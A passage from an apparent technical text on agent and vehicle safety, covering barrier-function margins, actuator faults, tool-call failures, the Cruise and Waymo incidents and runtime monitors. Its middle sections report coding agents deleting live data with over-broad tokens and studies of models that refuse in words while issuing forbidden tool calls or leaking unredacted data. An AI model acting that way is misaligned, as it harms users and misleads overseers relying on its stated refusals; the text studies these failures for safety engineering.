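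For the car, a is the acceleration and |B| is the reaction time plus the speed divided by the braking deceleration, which is at most 2.375 s at speeds up to 15 m/s. If the brakes can fall short by 1 m/s² and α is 0.5 per second, h may drop to −4.75 m, meaning the car could be 4.75 m closer to the obstacle than its stopping rule allows.

A stricter condition shrinks this excess. It requires the chosen action to satisfy:

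A + B × a ≥ −α × h + B² / ε

where ε is a positive number that the designer picks. The extra term demands most where actions have the strongest effect on h, which is also where a wrong action does most damage. With the disturbance included:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h + B² / ε − |B| × δ

The sum of the last two terms reaches its minimum, −ε × δ² / 4, when |B| = ε × δ / 2. So h can never fall below −ε × δ² / (4 × α), however large B is, and halving ε halves how far this bound lies below zero.

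With ε at 2 (in metres and seconds), the car's possible excess falls from 4.75 m to 1 m, but the car must stop accelerating at 57.2 m instead of 51.6 m. With ε at 1, the excess would be 0.5 m, but a car at 15 m/s on the edge of its safe set would have to command 8.7 m/s² of braking, more than its brakes can deliver. The proof assumes that the controller can always apply the action the condition requires, so a designer can't make ε as small as they like.

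In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) reduced unnecessary caution by letting ε vary with h. ε is large deep inside the safe set, where the extra term has little effect, and small near the edge, which makes the machine cautious where it needs to be.

These bounds are useful for small errors. Brakes at half strength can fall 4 m/s² short of a full command. The excess grows with the square of δ, so it rises from 1 m to 16 m. A margin that large is no better than planning for bad brakes from the start.

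### Planning for a failed actuator

Fault-tolerant control is the branch of control engineering that deals with complete actuator failures. One method is to choose only actions that would remain safe if an actuator failed at any moment. Hydraulic brakes, for example, usually have two separate circuits. If each provides half of the braking force, a car that must remain safe after losing either one has to keep a gap of 35.6 m at 15 m/s, even while both work.

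The other method is to detect the fault and switch to a new controller with a new safe set. The car keeps a 21.6 m gap while its brakes are healthy, and if it loses a circuit, it slows to 11.3 m/s so that it can again stop within that distance. This is much less restrictive, but it protects the car only if the fault is detected before the car has to brake for an obstacle. A complete second braking system preserves full braking force, but the time needed to detect the failure and switch over adds to the stopping distance. At 15 m/s, a 0.3 s delay adds 4.5 m.

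A stuck actuator can be worse than one that stops working. If a thruster on an underwater robot jams at 30% of its maximum force, the opposite thruster has to use 30% of its own to cancel it, which leaves less for manoeuvring.

After a serious failure, the controller may also have to give up control of some of the agent's motion. Mueller and D'Andrea showed in 2014 that a drone with four propellers can keep flying after losing one. The remaining propellers can't stop the drone from spinning, so the controller lets it spin and uses them to control height and position. A shield designed around the undamaged drone's limits would probably treat the spin as a violation and interfere, so the safety policy has to change along with the controller.

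Designers have to decide in advance which failures to cover. A machine with four propellers has four possible single failures and six possible pairs, and it needs a safe response to each one it is supposed to survive.

### Tool calls that do something else

Software agents' tool calls can fail in ways comparable to mechanical failures such as worn brakes. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate three types: the agent picks an action that contradicts its own reasoning, it invokes the right tool incorrectly, or the tool fails while running. It is hard to identify from a log which of these or other failures occurred. The best language model they tried on its own, GPT-5.1, diagnosed only 18% of their test cases correctly. Their own tool, which first converts the log into a graph of reasoning and action steps, scored between 28% and 54% on runs where they had deliberately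 inserted a failure.

An agent can choose an acceptable action but carry it out with the wrong parameters. In a 2026 Cursor forum post, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user describes an agent that tried to delete one plug-in folder. Because the quotation marks around the path were broken, the command began deleting from the root of the D drive. It removed games and other files, bypassing the Recycle Bin. A tool that takes the path as a separate argument, rather than as text inside a longer command, avoids this kind of mistake.

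A tool may also affect more than its description suggests. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports one such case. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder somewhere else. A deletion tool that follows a junction can empty a folder that the agent never named.

**Partial completion.** A task often takes several commands, and later ones depend on earlier ones. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a case reported by the product manager Anuraag Gupta, in which Google's Gemini CLI coding assistant tried to create a folder and move files into it. The assistant failed to create the folder but carried on as if it existed. When a destination folder is missing, a move command can rename the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before it until only one was left.

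The assistant could have prevented this by checking that the folder existed before the first move. Tools can also make such errors easier to notice. Song and colleagues had tools report how each command had changed the agent's position in the environment. This and other changes to the tools raised success rates by an average of 6.7% to 12.5% without any change to the model.

**Repeated execution.** Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay £200. The bank pays, but its reply gets lost and the request times out. The agent can't tell whether the payment failed or only the reply did, and if it tries again, the bank may pay a second £200. The usual remedy is to attach a unique identifier to the request and reuse it for every attempt, so that the bank can recognise a repeat and return the original result without paying again. This works only if the surrounding program keeps the identifier, because an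 agent that writes a new request for each attempt will probably create a new identifier too.

**The world can change between an agent's check and its action.** For example, a colleague may save a file in a folder after an agent has found the folder empty but before the agent deletes it. A tool can prevent this by combining the check and the deletion in one operation that nothing can interrupt, such as "delete this folder only if it is empty".

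### A staging deletion that reached live data

The PocketOS deletion combined several of these problems. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026), the company's founder writes that the agent found its access token in a file unrelated to the task. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging area. It hadn't checked whether the live system used the same storage volume.

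An explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the choice. If this explanation is roughly right, the agent chose to delete test data, but its command deleted live data. The command did not distinguish between the two. Deleting any data broke the agent's explicit instructions, so this was also a decision failure.

The hosting company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), adds that deleting a volume had different effects depending on where the request came from. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request to the API deleted the volume immediately. An agent that had learned about deletion from the dashboard would have wrongly expected the same 48-hour window when using the API.

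The two accounts disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been narrower. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. Both can be partly right, since a token limited to one project could still have allowed every operation in it.

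When Crane wrote about the deletion more than 30 hours later, his company was running on a three-month-old backup, and its car-rental customers were rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data from its own copies, and it now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours too.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A language model can decline a request in its reply and still issue the tool call that fulfils it. The surrounding program executes the call regardless of the reply. Anyone who tests the agent by reading only its replies will record this as a refusal.

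*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested seven models, mostly from 2024, that could read files, write files and run Python code for up to ten turns. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six of the seven models objected in words, but four of those six (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) used their tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient file several times and then tried to run code that would remove the record.

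The study is small, as its authors acknowledge. Each model attempted this task once under the main set-up, and any tool call counted as a failure, so some of the four agents counted as failing may only have looked at the file. The result shows that the mismatch occurs but gives little indication of how often.

Yu and colleagues also looked for agents that made the same tool call at least three times in a row. GPT-4o did so in the deletion task and in both of the study's ethical dilemmas, one of which was whether to move a patient up a waiting list to save a child. Llama-3.1 did so even when asked for a simple average. It found the right answer early on but kept recalculating it until its turns ran out. This wasted only a little computing time, but the same behavior would be expensive if the repeated call made a payment.

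A larger test comes from Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and used requests that tried to talk the models into retrieving or exporting protected data. They also varied the standing instructions. One version was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use tools freely. Altogether they analysed 17,420 runs, including harmless requests as a control. The table shows the percentage of runs on harmful requests in which the model refused in words but also attempted a forbidden call:

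| Model | Neutral | Told to check | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 7% | 4% | 8% |

A model that never refuses scores zero, so a low figure isn't necessarily good. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more revealing. When GPT-5.2 was encouraged to use tools, that share was 79% (211 of 266 refusals), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even when told to check first, the six models produced 219 such cases, about 5% of the total.

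Part of the gap probably comes from models refusing after they have made the tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira judged refusal from the model's final message, which came after all its tool calls. A model could therefore look up a patient's records and then refuse to share them. That is still a failure, since the records are now in its decision state, but it is less serious than exporting them. A refusal that follows a deletion call comes too late to prevent the deletion. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also found cases of models refusing in text after issuing the call.

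Other cases are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced sensitive details, such as social security numbers, with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but sent the real ones in the tool call. In one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to help, but then requested four live passwords and keys on the grounds that the access controls would block anything improper. The controls did block the requests, because they happened to be switched on in that run.

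Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched versions of the same harmful requests, one as plain chat and others with tools available. In the ordinary tool version, the models made unsafe calls on some of the requests they refused in chat, from 10% of them for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. These two models refused at fairly similar rates in chat (67% and 75%), so a chat test would have given almost no warning of the difference. But the chat and tool versions were run separately and worded differently, so the tools may not account for the whole effect.

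Gupta and colleagues then looked inside the models for an explanation. Earlier research had found a pattern of internal activity that tends to accompany refusals. This pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat removed between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B, mostly because the models stopped calling tools. At least 80% of the remaining calls were still unsafe. The pattern seems to influence whether a model acts more than how safely it acts, so it may be more useful as a warning signal than as a control.

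Training models to refuse harmful requests in text can also reduce harmful tool calls, but not reliably. *Before Retrieval Begins* describes fine-tuning models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. In three cases, the models made fewer harmful tool calls and otherwise behaved normally. Other models became less useful. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools even for harmless requests.

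A simple precaution is for the surrounding program to withdraw a model's tools for the rest of the task once the model refuses. This would have stopped the agent that objected to deleting the patient's record and then tried to delete it. It would not stop calls made before the refusal, which need to be checked themselves.

### Making actions reversible

Since some wrong actions will get through, designers also try to make them repairable. They can preview an action's effects, delay making it final, or keep a way to undo it.

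Terraform, the tool in Grigorev's accident, can do a dry run, which lists what it would create, change or delete without making the changes. Grigorev caught the unwanted duplicates early because he saw an unexpectedly long list of new resources. About an hour later, the agent ran the deletion with automatic approval, without him reviewing the list first, and he learned what it had deleted when the website went down. He now has the agent produce the list, reads it himself and runs the command by hand.

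A dry run can miss effects that the tool does not account for, and it reflects only the conditions at the time of the run. If someone changes the state file afterwards, the list of planned changes may be wrong. To guard against this, Terraform can save a plan and will not apply it if the state file has changed since.

Staged execution collects changes without applying them. Railway's dashboard lets a user add a service or remove a database, review all the changes together and discard any of them before deployment. The 48-hour delay on deletions works on the same principle, but somebody has to notice in time. A volume deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday is gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, possibly before anyone is back at work.

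Recovering deleted data requires a backup that the same mistake can't delete. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared with his database, and PocketOS's were stored in the volume that the agent deleted. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program tests the latest backup by restoring it to a new database and running a query. He also switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's settings. As he points out, anyone with the right permissions can switch it off, so it slows down an accidental deletion but won't stop an agent that has those permissions and switches the protection off to finish its task.

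Some actions can't be undone. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the examples of an email that the wrong person has already read, mistaken financial trades and damage to physical systems. A company can apologise for the email or buy back the shares, but that compensates for the action without reversing it. Reading data can be irreversible too if the agent exposes something that can't be changed the way a password can, such as a patient's medical history.

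Designers can make a few of these actions briefly reversible, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. In other cases, reversibility conflicts with the action's purpose. A company that must erase someone's personal data, for instance, hasn't done so while a recoverable copy remains.

Moving machines have even fewer options. A robot arm can approach an object slowly and grip it lightly before applying full force, which gives it a chance to back off. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards an obstacle can't wait for its decision to be reviewed, because every tenth of a second of delay leaves it 1.5 m less room to stop.

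## How failures spread and disable fallbacks

An error at one stage of the control cycle usually affects the stages after it. Even if those stages work perfectly, the agent chooses an action that suits a situation it isn't in. That action changes what the agent senses next, and it may interpret the new signals in a way that fits its original mistake.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software update in August 2025 changed how the company's cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus, and they drove on to clear its path. The rule hadn't changed, and it would have been right for a bus that was trying to leave.

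In a language-model agent, a mistake often returns to the agent's input as text. For example, the building-permit agent's false statement about the records was part of its decision state on the next turn, when it closed the permit.

### Errors that add up, multiply or fade

Whether a small error matters depends largely on how much of it survives each cycle. Suppose a robot's position estimate picks up a new error d in every cycle, and the old error carries over after being multiplied by g:

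error after this cycle = g × error before it + d

A robot that works out its position only by counting wheel turns never corrects its estimate, so g is 1. If d is 1 cm, the estimate is 50 cm out after 50 cycles. If the robot also sights a landmark every cycle and uses it to remove half the old error, g is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2 cm. Feedback can also make g larger than 1. A robot that looks for landmarks where it expects them may match the wrong ones, which pushes its estimate further off. With g at 1.1, the error reaches 11.6 m after 50 cycles.

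Confidence in a mistake can grow quickly when software counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a blurred image makes a wrong label look three times as likely as the right one. If the software treats five nearly identical images as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by three for each image and favours the wrong label by 243 to 1, although the last four images added almost no information.

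Errors can also multiply each other's effects within a single cycle. In the stopping example, half-strength brakes add 14.1 m to the braking distance at 15 m/s. Driving at 17 m/s instead of 15 adds 4 m with full-strength brakes. Together, the two errors add 22.1 m, about 4 m more than the sum of their separate effects, because the weak brakes also double the extra distance caused by the higher speed.

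Later stages can reduce an error if they can detect it. An agent with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. If a check after each step finds and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the chance that no mistake remains rises to 90%. However, a check that relies on the same wrong information as the agent will probably approve the mistake.

### A margin for several errors at once

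Suppose the car in the stopping example has three problems. Its range sensor overstates the gap by 5 m, its planner postpones braking for one second, and its brakes deliver half their force. To stop in time despite all three, it needs a much larger gap:

| Error | Extra distance | Total gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.6 m |
| Sensor overstates the gap | 5 m | 26.6 m |
| Planner postpones braking | 15 m | 41.6 m |
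| Brakes work at half strength | 14.1 m | 55.6 m |

A car without the extra margin hits the obstacle at its full 15 m/s, because the postponement leaves it no time to brake. If investigators replayed the crash with a perfect sensor alone or perfect brakes alone, the impact speed would be the same. If they removed only the postponement, the car would still hit at 12.3 m/s. Correcting one fault at a time could therefore lead them to conclude that the sensor and the brakes didn't matter.

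Keeping the full margin would reduce traffic flow and slow the car down. At 15 m/s, the 55.6 m gap is 3.7 seconds of driving. If every car in a lane kept that distance and each was 5 m long, the lane could carry about 890 cars an hour, compared with about 2,030 if they kept 21.6 m apart. Other drivers would also pull into the gap, and the car would have to drop back each time. On a street with only 21.6 m of visibility, it would have to slow to 7 m/s (25 km/h).

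Few designers would accept this for errors that almost never coincide. If each error occurred independently on one approach in 1,000, all three would coincide on one approach in a billion. A designer might then allow for only the largest error, the 15 m postponement. The resulting gap of 36.6 m would cover any one of the three errors, and two or more would coincide on about one approach in 333,000.

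Engineers sometimes combine independent errors by adding their squares and taking the square root, which here gives a total gap of 42.7 m. This method suits small random variations better than a postponement that either happens or doesn't.

Both savings depend on the errors being independent, which they often aren't. On a wet road, spray can degrade the sensor data, which can delay the planner's decisions, and the slippery surface can reduce braking.

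### Common-cause failure

The same problem affects fallbacks. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables both the agent and the protection meant to catch its errors. The probability that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the agent has failed)

When one cause can disable both the agent and its fallback, the fallback's ordinary failure rate understates how often both fail. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 uses. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million uses. But if 5% of the agent's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback, both fail about once in 20,000 uses, 50 times as often. Making the fallback ten times more reliable in other respects would hardly change this figure, because nearly all the double failures come from the shared cause.

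Two systems can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 10,000 in clear weather and one in ten in fog, and 1% of obstacles appear in fog. Each system then misses about one obstacle in 910 overall. If their misses were independent across all weather, both would miss the same obstacle about once in 830,000 cases. But both actually miss about one in 10,000, even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, because almost all the double misses happen in fog.

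An agent and its fallbacks can also rely on the same wrong information, as when the warehouse robot's planner and its two checks all used an out-of-date map. A backup can be stored in the same place as the data it protects, as at PocketOS.

Another shared resource is the staff who answer requests for help. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. On the Saturday of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers, which added to the congestion.

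A fairly small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 2,400 an hour. If a blackout produces 3,000 requests an hour, 600 are waiting after the first hour, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a person. The same staff might have had plenty of spare time on every previous day.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But a car that stops and asks for help when unsure needs a quick answer, so its designers have to consider how many others might ask at the same time. The stopped cars may also block one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult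 if remote assistance treats each car separately.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The reports are partly redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

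| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in view of the car's camera |
| −2.0 | The car loses its continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering |
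| 0 | The car hits her at 8.3 m/s and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car might have avoided the first impact. It was travelling at 8.2 m/s when she entered its lane, and braking at 8 m/s², it would have needed 4.2 m to stop. To stop in time, it had to react within about 0.3 s, but it took 0.53 s to send its braking command. The technical investigation also concluded that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked immediately. Koopman argues that the car should have taken precautions even earlier, because it had tracked her until she stopped in the next lane with traffic approaching.

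The investigation found no hardware or software fault, but the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar near the moment of impact. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a camera on the car's left side throughout. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. The car braked because the software detected something occupying the road ahead and assumed it could be a person. This caution partly made up for losing track of her, but the car braked too late to prevent the collision.

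The interpretation error then affected the fallback, because the software had to determine where the impact had occurred before choosing a response. It used the latest available object track, which put her beside the car instead of in front of it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the car could either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. According to the technical report, quoted in Dan Luu's notes on the investigation, the side-impact classification made the car pull over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error also contributed.

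Pulling over would probably have been reasonable after a light side impact. The car steered and accelerated as commanded, reaching 3.4 m/s, so there was no action failure. This was a common-cause failure, because the car chose its fallback using the same faulty track that had left it with no recognised pedestrian to brake for.

The first error then led to a second. One wheel spun against the pedestrian's leg while the others turned more slowly. According to Luu's notes, the software interpreted the difference as a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car before it had travelled the 100 feet (30 m) that Cruise had programmed as the maximum for such a manoeuvre. The second error limited the harm from the first only by luck, because the software still had not detected that somebody was under the car.

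Remote staff could have recognised the danger, since one later reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after it detects a collision, even if it blocks traffic. A stationary car uses up no stopping distance while it waits, whereas Uber's one-second hold at Tempe was dangerous because the car was still approaching a pedestrian at speed. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to move off quickly because the public had criticized earlier incidents in which they blocked streets.

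Cruise recalled all 950 units of its driverless system. It estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. It updated the collision software so that the car would stay still in the same situation. The update fixes the known mistake, but it doesn't show how the fallback would behave after a different collision that the sensors again failed to capture properly.

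### The Waymo car that got the wrong answer

Asking a person and waiting for the reply doesn't always help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The findings are preliminary, and NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus while the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed, but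 nobody crashed.

The car was right to stop and ask for help, and staying there would have been safe. The person's answer, "No", then replaced this safe default with a dangerous action. NTSB has not established why the person gave that answer. The vehicles passing the bus may have made its signals look inactive, but that is only a guess.

The question was also a poor one because it combined two others. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. If the car had sent separate questions about the bus, the lights and the stop arms, its software could have checked each answer against the camera images. For example, an answer that the stop arms were folded away would have conflicted with images of them sticking out.

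This incident happened after the recall for the prediction fault, and Waymo had finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. The new software prioritized staying still for a school bus over clearing its path, so a wrong prediction about the bus should no longer make a car drive on. But the update could not be expected to help a car that had been given the wrong answer about whether the bus's signals were active, which is a separate cause of the same violation.

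Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished the update. It will assess whether the update worked and look for the causes of the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the update failed.

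Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses, had received no citations since March, and would answer the agency's questions (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The absence of citations is encouraging but weaker evidence than an absence of violations, because schools are closed for part of that period and somebody has to detect a violation before issuing a citation. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, while the reports from Atlanta depended on people seeing the cars.

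The available totals are also hard to compare. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November 2025, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. News reports still cite that figure a year later, but it can't include the January incident. Koopman expects NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after the start of its investigation. Waymo could have reduced the risk without knowing the cause by agreeing to the district's request to stop operating while school buses were running, but it declined.

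### What a fallback needs

A fallback needs evidence that doesn't come from the part of the agent that may have failed. Cruise's collision software could have compared the object track with the camera images of the pedestrian's legs and the car's unusual movement. A second program that read the same track would have achieved little.

Koopman also recommends that a car should not move after a collision until it has determined the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. The Cruise car had been tracking a pedestrian seconds earlier and could no longer locate her. Under this rule, that would have been enough reason for it to stay still, even without recognising that she was trapped.

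The fallback could also have accounted for more than one interpretation, as shields for uncertain states do. If the car had allowed for both a side impact and a person underneath, it would have ruled out pulling over, which was acceptable only after a side impact. Staying still was acceptable in both cases, at least until someone could inspect the scene.

Staying still is sometimes the wrong default, though. Hundreds of cars waiting at dark traffic signals can block a city. Engineers call a stable stop after a failure a "minimal risk condition", but the standard that defines this term doesn't require the risk to be as low as possible, so the name can be falsely reassuring. Designers have to choose a default for each kind of situation and make it work even if nobody answers a request for help. For example, a car could treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it should usually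 stay still after hitting an unidentified object.

This is hardest in situations that designers consider too unlikely to plan for. In internal messages, Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" for regulators' questions about whether the car should have anticipated such a crash. A default for cases where the car can't identify what happened is more useful here than a longer list of specific accidents, because designers don't have to foresee the accident.

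**Checking the help.** A person's answer is also evidence that can be wrong, so the agent should weigh it against what it already has. Suppose the software gives a 90% probability that a school bus has active signals, and a remote agent answers this kind of question correctly 95% of the time. If the agent says "No", the probability that the signals are active falls only to 32%:

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

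Driving past a bus would be reckless if there were a one in three chance that children were boarding. A second agent's "No" would reduce the probability to 2.4%, but only if the two agents' mistakes were independent. If both saw the same unclear video, the second answer might add almost no information. Using another camera or waiting for a clearer view could help more than asking another person.

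One practical rule is to let an instruction to stop take effect immediately, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm, but to accept permission to proceed only if it agrees with the car's own evidence. If the two disagree, the car can stay put while a more senior person investigates. This would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a parked bus with a broken stop arm, and it would make the backlog worse in a blackout. Designers therefore have to reserve the strictest checks for actions that could seriously hurt someone, and provide enough staff to resolve the disagreements.

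Software agents need similar protection when they ask for approval. Grigorev relied on his agent's mistaken explanation when he gave approval, whereas a dry run would have given him evidence from the tool itself. The surrounding program should also accept approvals only through a channel that web pages, emails and other tool results can't write to, since agents in Chen's tests sometimes broke a protected rule after receiving a message falsely attributed to the operator.

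## Monitors and gates at run time

A fallback is useful only if something triggers it in time. A monitor checks, while the agent works, whether an assumption behind the safety policy still holds, and triggers the fallback if it doesn't. For example, a car can slow down when a monitor finds that its brakes have weakened. A gate checks each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. An agent that tidies files, for instance, can delete a folder only if the gate approves the request.

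### Turning a proof's assumptions into checks

A safety proof describes a mathematical model of a machine, so it applies to the real machine only while the two behave alike. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains how a method called ModelPlex checks whether they do. Engineers can complete most of the proof in advance, but not the steps that depend on certain facts about the real world. ModelPlex turns those steps into a monitor, which completes them using measurements taken while the machine runs.

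For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, the checks might look like this:

| Assumption in the proof | Check at run time | When the check works |
|---|---|---|
| Range readings are at most 0.2 s old | Compare each time stamp with the clock | At every reading |
| At most two of any ten readings are missing | Count the gaps among the last ten | At every reading |
| The obstacle is stationary | Compare the shrinking gap with the car's speed | After a few readings |
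| Full braking gives at least 8 m/s² | Compare measured and commanded deceleration | Only during hard braking |

The braking assumption is the hardest to check, because the car can't fully test it until it needs the brakes. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that a fallback can still recover if a monitor rejects a bad command before it reaches the motors or brakes. But if a monitor detects weak brakes during an emergency, the car has already used up part of its stopping distance.

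A monitor also cannot check an assumption that nobody wrote down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 54% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. They conclude that many safety analyses rely on accurate sensing without stating that assumption. An engineer who builds monitors from such a paper's list of assumptions would not monitor the sensors.

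### Combining several confidences

Many assumptions can't be checked with certainty at run time. A monitor may only be able to estimate, for example, that a car's position is 90% likely to be within the region the safety proof covers. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to use such estimates. Engineers first prove the system safe under explicit assumptions, then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate its confidence on recorded runs. Finally, they combine the confidences according to the logic of the proof.

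If the proof needs two assumptions to both hold, the simplest way to combine their confidences is to multiply them. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, whereas averaging would give 0.85. Averaging works especially badly when one assumption has almost certainly failed. With confidences of 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 0.5 but the product is about 0.05.

Multiplying treats the assumptions as independent, but Ruchkin and colleagues note that this may be wrong if their violations share a cause. Suppose each of two assumptions has a 90% chance of holding. If the proof needs both, multiplying gives 81%, but the true figure is 90% if they always fail together, so the monitor is merely too cautious. If the proof needs only one, as with two redundant sensors, assuming independence gives 99% when the true figure may be 90%, so the monitor could underestimate the risk tenfold.

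Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were within the region the proof covered, and the other estimated whether its recent movements fitted the model. A fin jammed in about a third of the 194 runs. The vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time when the proof's assumptions failed, so those assumptions were worth monitoring.

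The separate monitors predicted safety over the next 30 seconds with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.66. The product of their outputs reached 0.82, hardly better than the stronger monitor alone. A Bayesian method that learned how the two monitors behave together reached 0.92, but it needs recordings of both at once, so separate teams can't develop their monitors independently. In a second test, with a simulated car climbing a hill, the product helped more (0.78, compared with 0.70 and 0.67), but its highest confidences were still too high, even after calibration that penalised overconfidence. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined figure as an early warning, not as a final judgment of safety.

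### Evidence that builds up

A monitor shouldn't stop a robot over a single odd measurement, but it probably should after a long run of them. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that accumulates evidence with a known limit on false alarms. It tracks a function B, which resembles a barrier function but increases with danger. B is at least 1 outside the safe set, and the safety proof requires that B not increase on average from one step to the next.

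The monitor tests this requirement by keeping a score that starts at 1. After each step:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × rise in B)

λ works like the size of a bet that B will rise. The monitor sets λ before each step, using recent changes in B. If the proof's requirement holds, these bets don't make money on average, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, the monitor therefore raises the alarm at a score of 20. If every step raises the score by 10%, the alarm goes off after 32 steps.

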